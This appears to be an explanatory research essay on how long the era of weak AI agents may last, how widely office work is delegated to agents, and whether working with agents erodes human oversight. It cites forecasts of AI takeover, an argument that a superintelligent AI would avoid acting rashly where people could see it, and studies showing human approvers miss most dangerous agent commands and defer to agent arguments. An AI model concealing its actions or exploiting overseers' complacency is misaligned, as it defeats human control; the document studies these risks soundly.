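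Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and co-invented a standard method for training chatbots, has also become more alarmed. In September, he thought AI research might be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years, according to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*. In November, Christiano (2026) warned in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, with meaningful risk in the next 6 to 12 months. According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year.

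Christiano expects AI to automate AI research much as it has begun to automate maths. Patel makes the same comparison, noting that both fields reward persistence and combining ideas from different areas, and that in both, models can practice on thousands of problems with checkable answers. Patel calculates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much each week as a person.

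This comparison is weak because only part of AI research can be checked automatically. A program can confirm that a proof is correct or that a new training method improves a small model, but it can't determine which of a hundred possible methods deserves an expensive test on a large one. Agents also chose experiments badly in the open-ended research studies of 2026. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. These limits are a reason to doubt the one-year forecasts more than the three-year ones, because models have often learned such skills faster than people expected.

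These forecasters are also a small group who read the same evidence and influence one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Christiano and Cotra are married. It also notes that even among people who worry about such extreme risks, most expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

A deliberate slowdown could make the stage longer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow the pace of improvement. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed it. If companies halved the current pace, horizons would double about every 7 months, which would only be a return to the old rate. Horizons would then take 14 months to grow from a week to a month, instead of 7.

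### How good have the forecasts been?

People have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts were more accurate but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

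AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate AI progress, and they did so only slightly. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in 6 months, a good guess was 6 to 18 months. OpenAI predicted in September that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Multiplying that by the same one to three times gives a date between March 2028 and March 2031. The rule is based on much shorter forecasts and may not hold here, but if it does, OpenAI's date would be the early end of the range.

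In January, Cotra forecast that the best time horizon on METR's tests would reach 24 hours by December. By March, Cotra had replaced that with a guess of more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. If the best horizon was really about 40 hours in November, one more month at the current rate would bring it to roughly 50 by the end of the year, about twice the January forecast and half the March one. The newest measurements are uncertain enough that either forecast could turn out closer.

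The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed direction too. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that followed. The group deserves credit for publishing its revisions, but forecasts that move by years within months can't support precise plans.

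Todd's comparison is a good reason not to assume the stage will be long just because a short one sounds extreme. It is weaker evidence about the last row of the table, because someone can correctly predict a rapid rise in test scores and still be wrong about how soon an agent will handle a vague request from a busy manager.

### Why the length matters

People need time working with weak AI agents before experience can change how much autonomy they grant them. A company that has an agent migrate its billing system can see within days whether the totals match. It may not find out until the end of the financial year that the agent mishandled refunds, and it may need longer still to decide what agents should be allowed to do in other departments. A seven-month stage would give the company time for at most one such lesson, while a five-year stage would give it time for several, as well as for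 changes of staff and policy.

In *My AI Opinions*, written before METR's study came out, the blogger Scott Alexander compares how fast AI will spread with how fast it will improve by estimating the length of two gaps. Both start when AI can do 90% of knowledge jobs. The "diffusion gap" lasts until AI actually does half of those jobs, and the "superhuman gap" lasts until AI is clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields.

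| | 25% chance it is shorter than | 50% chance it is shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman gap | 1 year | 4 years |
| Diffusion gap | 3 years | 10 years |

Alexander expects the superhuman gap to be shorter because AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years in many fields, and the distance from expert level to the best people is smaller. In chess and Go, AI went from first beating professionals to beating everyone in only a few years. AI that improves itself could shorten the gap further, while shortages of computing power or of training data from the best people could lengthen it.

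To estimate how long AI will take to spread, Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs. AI companies' revenue has grown faster than computer companies' did at the same stage, so Alexander halves the estimate to about 10 years. AI could also install itself and train staff, which no earlier technology could do. Regulation is the strongest argument for a longer delay, although Alexander notes that it has held back Waymo's driverless cars by only about five years.

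If these estimates are roughly right, clearly superhuman AI will probably exist before most offices have finished adopting human-level AI. Weak AI agents would have even less time to spread. If they also needed ten years, a 7-month stage would cover about 6% of that period, and a 65-month stage about half.

Attitudes could change much faster than jobs, however. Alexander's diffusion gap ends only when AI does half of all knowledge work, but an office worker can form an opinion of agents after using one for a few weeks. Many people could do so even in a short stage if their employers let them use agents for long tasks, not just for drafting emails.

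A short stage would also leave less time for a warning incident. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before AI becomes too powerful to stop, an AI disaster will frighten people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the Covid pandemic did. One argument against this is that people will be slow to put AI in charge of anything dangerous, so superintelligent AI might appear in a laboratory first, and it would avoid acting rashly where people could see it.

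Some offices will also remain in this stage after the best models have moved beyond it. A firm might keep using an older agent because it is cheaper or has already passed a security review, so its staff could still be working with weak AI agents in 2029 even if a laboratory had built stronger ones in 2027. In that time, the staff would form habits suited to a system that fails on long projects and usually leaves signs when it does. When the firm upgraded, they might give the new agent the same freedom, or keep checking it in ways that no longer catch its mistakes.

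## How much office work has been handed to agents?

About half of US employees use AI at work, but probably only about 1% of US workers have given an agent a job that would take a person days. Agents do jobs that long mainly in software. One in five employees says AI now does all or nearly all of some task that used to go to a coworker or contractor, though most of those tasks are probably short.

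### Using AI, using it often and handing over a task

Surveys of AI adoption can measure whether people have ever used AI, how often they use it, or whether they hand tasks over to it. A lawyer who once had a chatbot shorten an email has used AI, and one who looks up cases with it every morning uses it often. A lawyer who asks an agent to investigate a company before a merger, and reads the report when it is done, has handed over a task, and is the only one of the three who has learned much about letting AI work alone.

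Most surveys measure the first two. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, 53% of US employees in August 2026 used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Gallup surveys a random sample of adults who work for an organization, including nurses and warehouse staff, so the figures for office workers alone are probably higher. SurveyMonkey (2026) found in the same quarter that three in ten workers use AI every day, nearly twice Gallup's figure, so any single percentage is only a rough guide.

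Most of this use is help with small pieces of work. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported that frequent users have spent less time searching and writing since they started using AI, but that most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Someone who had handed over whole projects would probably notice a change in both. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* found in the spring that 51% of AI users wrote or edited with it and 49% searched with it, but only 16%, or about 8% of all employees, used it to automate anything.

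The US Census Bureau surveys businesses instead of workers. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share at a quarter in December 2026. Older figures are lower partly because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

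A firm counts as a user even if only one employee uses AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which analyzes a longer version of the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. More than half of these firms used AI in three or fewer business functions, and two thirds used it only to help workers with tasks, not to take any over.

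The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Only 37% said AI had contributed anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier, although 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Of the respondents who described their own use of AI, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may know more about company plans than about how their staff use agents.

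Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring the third kind of use. In July, Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed adults about ten common kinds of knowledge work. Twenty percent said AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common of these tasks, at 7%.

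The 20% figure could be too high or too low as a measure of delegation to agents. The survey didn't ask how long the tasks took, so a worker would count if a chatbot now summarized documents that a junior colleague used to summarize. It also left out tasks that workers once did themselves and now give to AI, so it wouldn't count a programmer for handing over a week of their own work.

### Which occupations use agents

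In Epoch AI's survey, workers reported relying on AI most for software design. Among those who design computer systems or software, 57% used AI for the task, and 10% said AI did all or nearly all of it. In each of the other nine kinds of office work, fewer than 7% said AI did that much. Only a quarter of the people who maintain records used AI to do so, although much of that work is repetitive and easy to check.

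Gallup found that 44% of workers in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, which would include most lawyers, accountants and consultants. In the other seven industries, the share ranged from 8% to 17%. These figures include every kind of AI use, so they are better evidence of where agents could spread quickly than of where agents already do the work.

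McKinsey's survey asked about agents, which it defined as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists the shares of respondents whose organizations had gone beyond trials: 12% in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. A separate question in the same survey, about coding agents across the whole organization, gave about 20%, so even for software the wording of the question can double the result.

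Large companies are adopting agents much faster than smaller ones. Among respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, the share whose company was scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. The survey question didn't mention task length, so these figures could include companies whose agents only sort incoming emails.

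Task length matters especially in customer service. An agent that answers a question about a late parcel does a few minutes of work, and a company could automate most such questions without using a weak AI agent. In McKinsey's survey, service operations were among the functions in which companies most often said AI had cut costs, but this is little evidence of whether agents can do days of work. The same is true of a survey by another consultancy, BCG (2026), in which more than two thirds of employees said AI had taken over simpler tasks and left them with more complex ones.

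Senior people also use AI more than their staff. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 51% of leaders used AI at least a few times a week in spring 2026, compared with 36% of managers and 26% of employees who don't manage anyone. The people who decide how much an agent may do are therefore more likely to use AI often than the people who would work alongside it. But they may have used it mostly for reading and writing, and so have learned little about how an agent behaves on a week-long migration.

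### Review becomes the bottleneck

An employee who hands days of work to an agent still has to specify the result and check it. Suppose that specifying a week-long task takes half a day and reviewing the result takes a day. The employee can then get through at most 3.3 such tasks in a five-day week, even if the agent finishes each one instantly. Halving the review time would raise that limit to five.

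Software teams have already run into this problem. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of practitioners' writing on the subject, drew on articles with titles such as "AI Hasn't Made Developers Faster, It's Made Their Review Queues Longer!"

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them completed, and gave them a year to do it. The company did not limit spending on commercial AI coding tools. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests, and the average developer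 was submitting 44 a month, up from 21.

AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think those methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

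The company also had more developers submitting pull requests, so the total tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received at least one review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

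The number of pull requests tripled. People left review comments on 21% of them, which is about two thirds more commented reviews than before. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of these pull requests rose roughly ninefold.

Code quality did not get obviously worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed, or "reverted", fell slightly. After submitting AI-written code, developers were no more likely to fix a bug next than to add a new feature. These results are some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the tests are weak. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and neither measure would show that the code had slowly become harder to understand or maintain.

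The company is also a better example of frequent AI use than of the use of weak AI agents. Its median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines of code. A few changes of that size might have taken a person days, but most were probably much shorter tasks. Its developers had a lot of practice specifying and checking AI's work in small pieces, but perhaps very little in leaving an agent alone to do a week's worth of work.

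Human review has dropped similarly in public code where people use AI most heavily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI involvement, unchanged since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once. The comparable rate was about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were common, so part of the difference from the 80% rate predates them.

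Even code that passes review may not become a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

Slow review could explain part of that gap, but so could testing or the time it takes to decide what to build. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because the 180% is the top of a range and a team that releases monthly may put more into each release. Downloads also depend on demand, and people won't install three times as many apps just because developers can write them. He and colleagues counted code changes, not releases, so their company could have had the same problem without it showing in the results.

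The need for review could limit how much work is handed to agents more in other fields than in software. A programmer can run tests before reading any code, but a law firm partner has no such tests for a merger report and may have to reread the contracts. In Epoch AI's survey, workers used 66% of AI's results with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before.

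### How fast agents will spread

*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes two camps that disagree about how fast AI will change office work. The "alarmed", who include Anthropic's chief executive, expect AI to do most white-collar tasks reliably within 5 to 10 years, and employers to adopt it quickly. The "patient" expect the change to take several decades. They include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

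The main argument for rapid adoption is cost. AI can work all night and costs less than a person, and top law firms bill more than $1,000 an hour, so the reward for replacing even part of that work is large. Employers who hesitate may also face new competitors built around AI from the start.

Narayanan and Kapoor think several obstacles will slow this down, and reliability is one of the most important. They found that models became much more capable in the nearly two years to the end of 2025, but only modestly more consistent. If an agent is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, someone still has to check all its work. In 2026, OpenAI's agents also improved much more on long tasks than in reliability.

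Others in the patient camp doubt that agents can do enough of the work. Tawil cites the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. The best agent of 2025 passed 2.5% of the projects. By March 2026 the best score was only 4.17%, by Claude Opus 4.6 Cowork, though much stronger models have appeared since.

Organizations also have to change before they can use agents fully. A company's records may sit in a dozen old systems that don't work together. It may be unclear who is liable when an agent makes an expensive mistake. Licensing rules also limit what AI may do in law, medicine and finance. Tawil gives the example of electricity, which took more than 40 years to transform factories because owners had to redesign their floors to benefit from it.

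The company He and colleagues studied offers some support to each side. It had willing managers, a deadline and generous AI budgets, but took ten months to double its output. Developers gained only about 12% when they first started using AI, and needed around nine months of practice to double their output. AI adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. If old code slows AI down this much, old billing systems and approval procedures probably will too. But ten months is very short compared with the 40 years that factories needed.

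Daily use of AI is growing slowly, from 15% of employees in Gallup's spring survey to 16% in its summer survey. At one point a quarter, it would take eight and a half years to reach half of employees, and it would rise by only two or three points if the weak-agent stage lasted seven months. These are rough estimates, because a one-point change is too small to measure reliably and adoption of a new technology often speeds up before it levels off.

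The amount of work each user gives to AI is growing much faster. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code, its main coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that the value of coding-agent use among OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. So the patient camp could be right about how many people use agents, while a small group of heavy users hands over more and more of its work.

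Employers have predicted their use of AI fairly accurately so far. In early 2025 about 9% of firms in the Census survey planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had reached about that level by the end of June. Between last December and May, 20 to 23% expected to be using it within six months, slightly below the 25% adoption that Fortune reported this December. These figures don't look like the sudden takeover that the alarmed camp expects, but firms would be poor at predicting one if agents became much more dependable within a few months.

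The main disagreement is over whether companies will have to reorganize their work around agents. If they do, experience with earlier technologies is a good guide, and adoption will probably take decades. If agents become good enough to cope with messy records, unclear instructions and old software, as a capable new employee does, companies could adopt them with far less reorganization. But such agents would be close to the end of the weak-agent stage, so slow adoption seems more likely during the stage itself, especially outside software.

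### How many people have the relevant experience

If working with an agent changes what people will let AI do, the change can reach only as many people as have worked with one. The table shows the survey results as numbers of people, assuming that about 160 million people work in the US.

| Experience | Share of US workers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at work at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 53% | 85 million |
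| Use it at least a few times a week (Gallup) | 32% | 51 million |
| Use it every day (Gallup) | 16% | 26 million |
| AI does nearly all of a task that someone else used to do (Epoch AI) | 20% | 32 million |
| Use AI for help with coding (Kemp) | 8% | 13 million |
| Have AI do nearly all of their software work (estimate) | 1 to 2% | 2 million |
| Have handed an agent days of work | about 1% or less | no survey |

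The estimate of 2 million combines two surveys. In Epoch AI's survey, 57% of people who design systems or software used AI for that work and 10% had AI do nearly all of it, which is about one in six of those who used it. Applying that share to the 13 million people who use AI for coding gives a little over 2 million. The last row is lower because some of these people only give AI short tasks. It leaves out people who delegate long tasks in other fields, but surveys of finance, law and consulting give little reason to think there are many yet.

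More people have probably seen an agent's work than have delegated work to one. A reviewer at He and colleagues' company might read AI-written code every day without writing the instructions for it. That reviewer would see the code's mistakes without benefiting from the time saved. A client who receives an agent's report may not know that an agent wrote it.

Most people have not yet had an AI do a long task alone, so their opinions about letting it do so must come from short tasks, other people's accounts and the news. Those who have are mostly in software, where agents perform best and mistakes are easiest to find, so they may overestimate how well agents would do in other fields.

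## Does working with agents make people trust them to act alone?

People who use coding agents a lot require advance approval for fewer of the agents' actions. They still correct much of the work, and some have probably just got tired of being asked. No one yet knows whether months of working with an agent make people more willing to let AI act alone, although a large employer could test this fairly easily.

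### From small tasks to standing permission

The argument that use leads to acceptance starts with an agent doing well at small tasks. Its user keeps finding nothing wrong, so they check less and then let the agent do more without asking. Once many people have done the same, the wider permission seems normal, and new users grant it from the start.

For example, an office manager might have an agent write reminders to customers with unpaid bills. At first the manager reads every reminder before sending it. After 200 good ones, the manager reads only one in ten, and later lets the agent send them on its own. A new colleague sees the reminders going out automatically and doesn't wonder whether someone should be reading them.

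*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) includes a forecast of this kind about shopping. The scenario opens in mid-2025 with agents that can order food or add up a month's expenses, but that ask the user to confirm each purchase. Most people want to keep that step at first, but over the next few years "automatically allowing small purchases becomes normalized as the AIs become more reliable". The early agents are unreliable, and people trade stories about the tasks they bungle, so in this scenario acceptance grows despite visible failures.

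People could let an agent make small purchases without trusting it much, since a $20 limit caps what they can lose. Letting it do the equivalent of a week's work alone requires much more trust, and the forecast about purchases doesn't cover that.

### What experienced users do

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how much people let agents do alone. It covered millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had done around 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until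 it stops.

Both figures can rise together because approval and interruption are both ways of supervising an agent. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, but users who have switched approval off have to step in while the agent is working. Anthropic therefore interprets this as experienced users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

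Experience may not have caused all of the change. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, points out that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. Some users may have wanted it to act more independently from the start but taken a while to change the setting.

Users who reach 750 sessions are also unusual. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new users always let the agent run freely and the other 800 never do. If 500 of the cautious users stop using the agent and everyone else stays, the share who let it run freely rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed their behavior.

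The median turn in these sessions took 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that this growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic concludes that users let agents do less than the agents are capable of, and compares the 45 minutes with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran, not how long a person would take to do the same work.

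Users also keep checking results after they stop checking each action. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5 to 5.2% of turns but asked for corrections after about 46% of their prompts. That rate was similar when people left all the coding to the agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, so most of the supervision came from users.

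People seem to give agents control of the method sooner than control of the goal. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and found that people mostly decided what to build and the agent mostly decided how. This fits the first steps of the argument that using agents makes people more accepting of them. It is much weaker evidence that people would let an agent choose its own goals or run for days without anyone looking at the results.

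### When approval becomes a habit

By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had decided that asking users to approve each action did little good. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent submitted for approval, which suggests that they read plans much more closely than individual commands.

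Many users had been turning off permission requests anyway. By June, 62% had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips the checks. A shell command can delete a company's files, so a little over a year after *AI 2027* was published, these developers were already letting agents take much bigger risks than the small purchases it describes.

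Anthropic then tested how well people catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in a practice environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, it replaced the text of an ordinary request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers' answers had no effect on what the computer did. Anthropic compared their answers with the decisions of "auto mode", in which a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The counts below are calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

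| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have caught 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so the testers added almost nothing. They also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

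The testers had little to lose, and developers are probably more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It reports that among its business customers, developers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive already. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout a session.

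Psychologists call this automation complacency, and they knew about it long before language models. In one well-known experiment, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept changing. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears mainly when people have other work to do at the same time, that experts are prone to it too, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. An office worker who supervises an agent while answering email is in much the same position as the people in that experiment.

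On August 14, auto mode became the default for Claude Code users on Anthropic's individual and team plans, and in October the company announced that it would extend the mode to most of its apps. New users now start at the last step in the argument for acceptance, with an agent that acts without asking, rather than reaching it through growing trust. Anthropic changed the default largely because people were bad at checking the agent's actions, and it replaced their approval with an automatic check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

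### What happens when people see mistakes

Seeing an automated system make mistakes can make people trust it less. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, the task was to forecast how well business school applicants had later done, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data, such as test scores and work experience. Participants were randomly assigned to see how their own practice forecasts for 15 applicants turned out, how the model's turned out, both, or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more applicants.

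People's errors were 15 to 29% larger than the model's in the experiments on applicants, and almost twice as large in two experiments on airline traffic. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Of the participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better than the person, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was a little over 3 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen its results and about 2.5 among those who had. People's confidence in their own forecasts hardly changed, although they made larger errors than the model.

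Participants were more willing to choose the model's forecasts over another person's than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whose own forecasts the algorithm would replace. If so, an accountant may be less willing to let an agent prepare accounts than a client who only sees the finished ones.

The same three researchers found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Most office agents already let users modify the output by editing a draft or asking for changes. In the 2015 experiments, people had to choose either the model's forecasts or a person's for the whole round, so the results probably exaggerate how readily people would abandon an agent.

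Other experiments have found that people start out favoring algorithms. In a 2019 study, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore called this algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice, and could then change their guess. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. They hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake, which may be why the result differs from Dietvorst's.

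Together, these experiments suggest that an agent's effect on trust depends on which of its mistakes people see. A user who catches an agent paying the same bill twice in its first week may go back to paying bills by hand. After three months of good work, the user may have stopped checking and miss the same mistake.

### Leaving judgment to the agent

Many of an agent's decisions have no clearly right answer, so its user can't learn from them whether to trust it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how often experts let an agent make such decisions for them. They asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code to evaluate an advice program for farms and recommend whether to expand it. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two reasonable options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favored, and it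 then made the best honest case for that option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, they would have chosen it about half the time. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* adds that when analysts had already stated a preference and the agent argued for the other option, they switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when the agent agreed with them. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in explaining their decisions, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

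As TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out, accepting a good argument for a reasonable method is not the same as giving up one's own judgment. The effect on the final recommendation was also much weaker. When the agent leaned towards expanding the program, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way, and that difference could be due to chance. The trial covered a single task, so it can't show whether people defer more after months with an agent. It shows that an expert's approval may be a weak independent check, even if the expert believes the decision was their own.

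People may also follow AI when it is wrong. TecnoAndroid describes a July 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. The researchers deliberately gave some of them wrong suggestions from an AI. That group said "I don't know" much less often, and their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. They accepted the AI's plausible answers because that was easier than working out their own, not because the AI had a good record.

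### What workers say they want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations which parts of their jobs they would like agents to take over. Their answers, collected between January and May 2025, are in a database called WORKBank. The workers rated 844 tasks from their own jobs on a scale from 1 (they didn't want AI to do the task at all) to 5 (they wanted AI to do it entirely). The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and about 6% averaged 2 or less.

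These ratings measure what workers want more than what they trust. Workers rated tasks on the assumption that an AI system could do the whole task, so a worker who doubted this could still give a high rating. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in 69% of favorable ratings, was to free up time for more valuable work.

Trust came up in a different part of the survey, where workers described how they imagined using AI in their daily work. There, 28% expressed fear or another negative feeling. Of that group, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or reliability, 23% feared losing their jobs and 16% disliked AI's lack of human qualities. Lack of trust was the most common worry, but only about 13% of all the workers raised it. More may have shared it, since nobody asked them about trust directly.

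Most workers also wanted to stay involved. In 45% of the occupations, the most common preference was an equal partnership with the agent. Shao and colleagues found that workers generally wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought the tasks needed, and expect this difference to cause friction as agents improve. Their survey predates agents that could do a day's work, so it is best read as showing what people wanted before they had much experience of delegation.

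*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), published in November, is a more recent survey of developers, who have experience working with agents. In 66% of the answers about granting agents more autonomy, developers asked for reliable work. But in 59%, they asked for agents that work within set limits, let people see what they are doing, or can undo their actions. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could "access, modify, delete, or deploy", without having to supervise every action.

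Such limits let people give agents more autonomy without trusting them more. A company might let an agent work on a copy of its billing records all weekend because the worst it could do is ruin the copy. Someone who looked only at the hours of unsupervised work might overestimate how much the company trusts the agent.

People can also want AI's help without trusting it. Anthropic interviewed 125 scientists in 2025, and 91% wanted more help from AI in their research. But according to The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds*, the time they spent checking its results often canceled out the time it saved. Even Anthropic's engineers and researchers, who used Claude heavily, said in August 2025 that they could fully delegate only 0 to 20% of their work. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that they mostly delegated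 tasks that were easy to check or boring. The share is probably higher now, but any rise would be partly due to how much agents have improved since then, and not just to another year of heavy use.

### Justified trust and a week's work

Trust in an agent is justified if its user has good evidence that it does this kind of task well. Habit also makes users check less, whether or not they have such evidence. Justified trust and habit can look the same to an observer, but they should differ when the task changes. If an agent that had been sending payment reminders started issuing refunds, a user with justified trust would go back to checking its work, while a user who had stopped checking out of habit would not.

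An agent's success on short tasks is poor evidence that it will succeed on long ones. By METR's curve, an agent that completes half of week-long tasks and 80% of day-long ones completes about 96% of hour-long ones. A person who gives it mostly hour-long tasks would rarely see it fail and might reasonably stop checking its work. If they then let it do week-long migrations unchecked, it would fail at about half of them.

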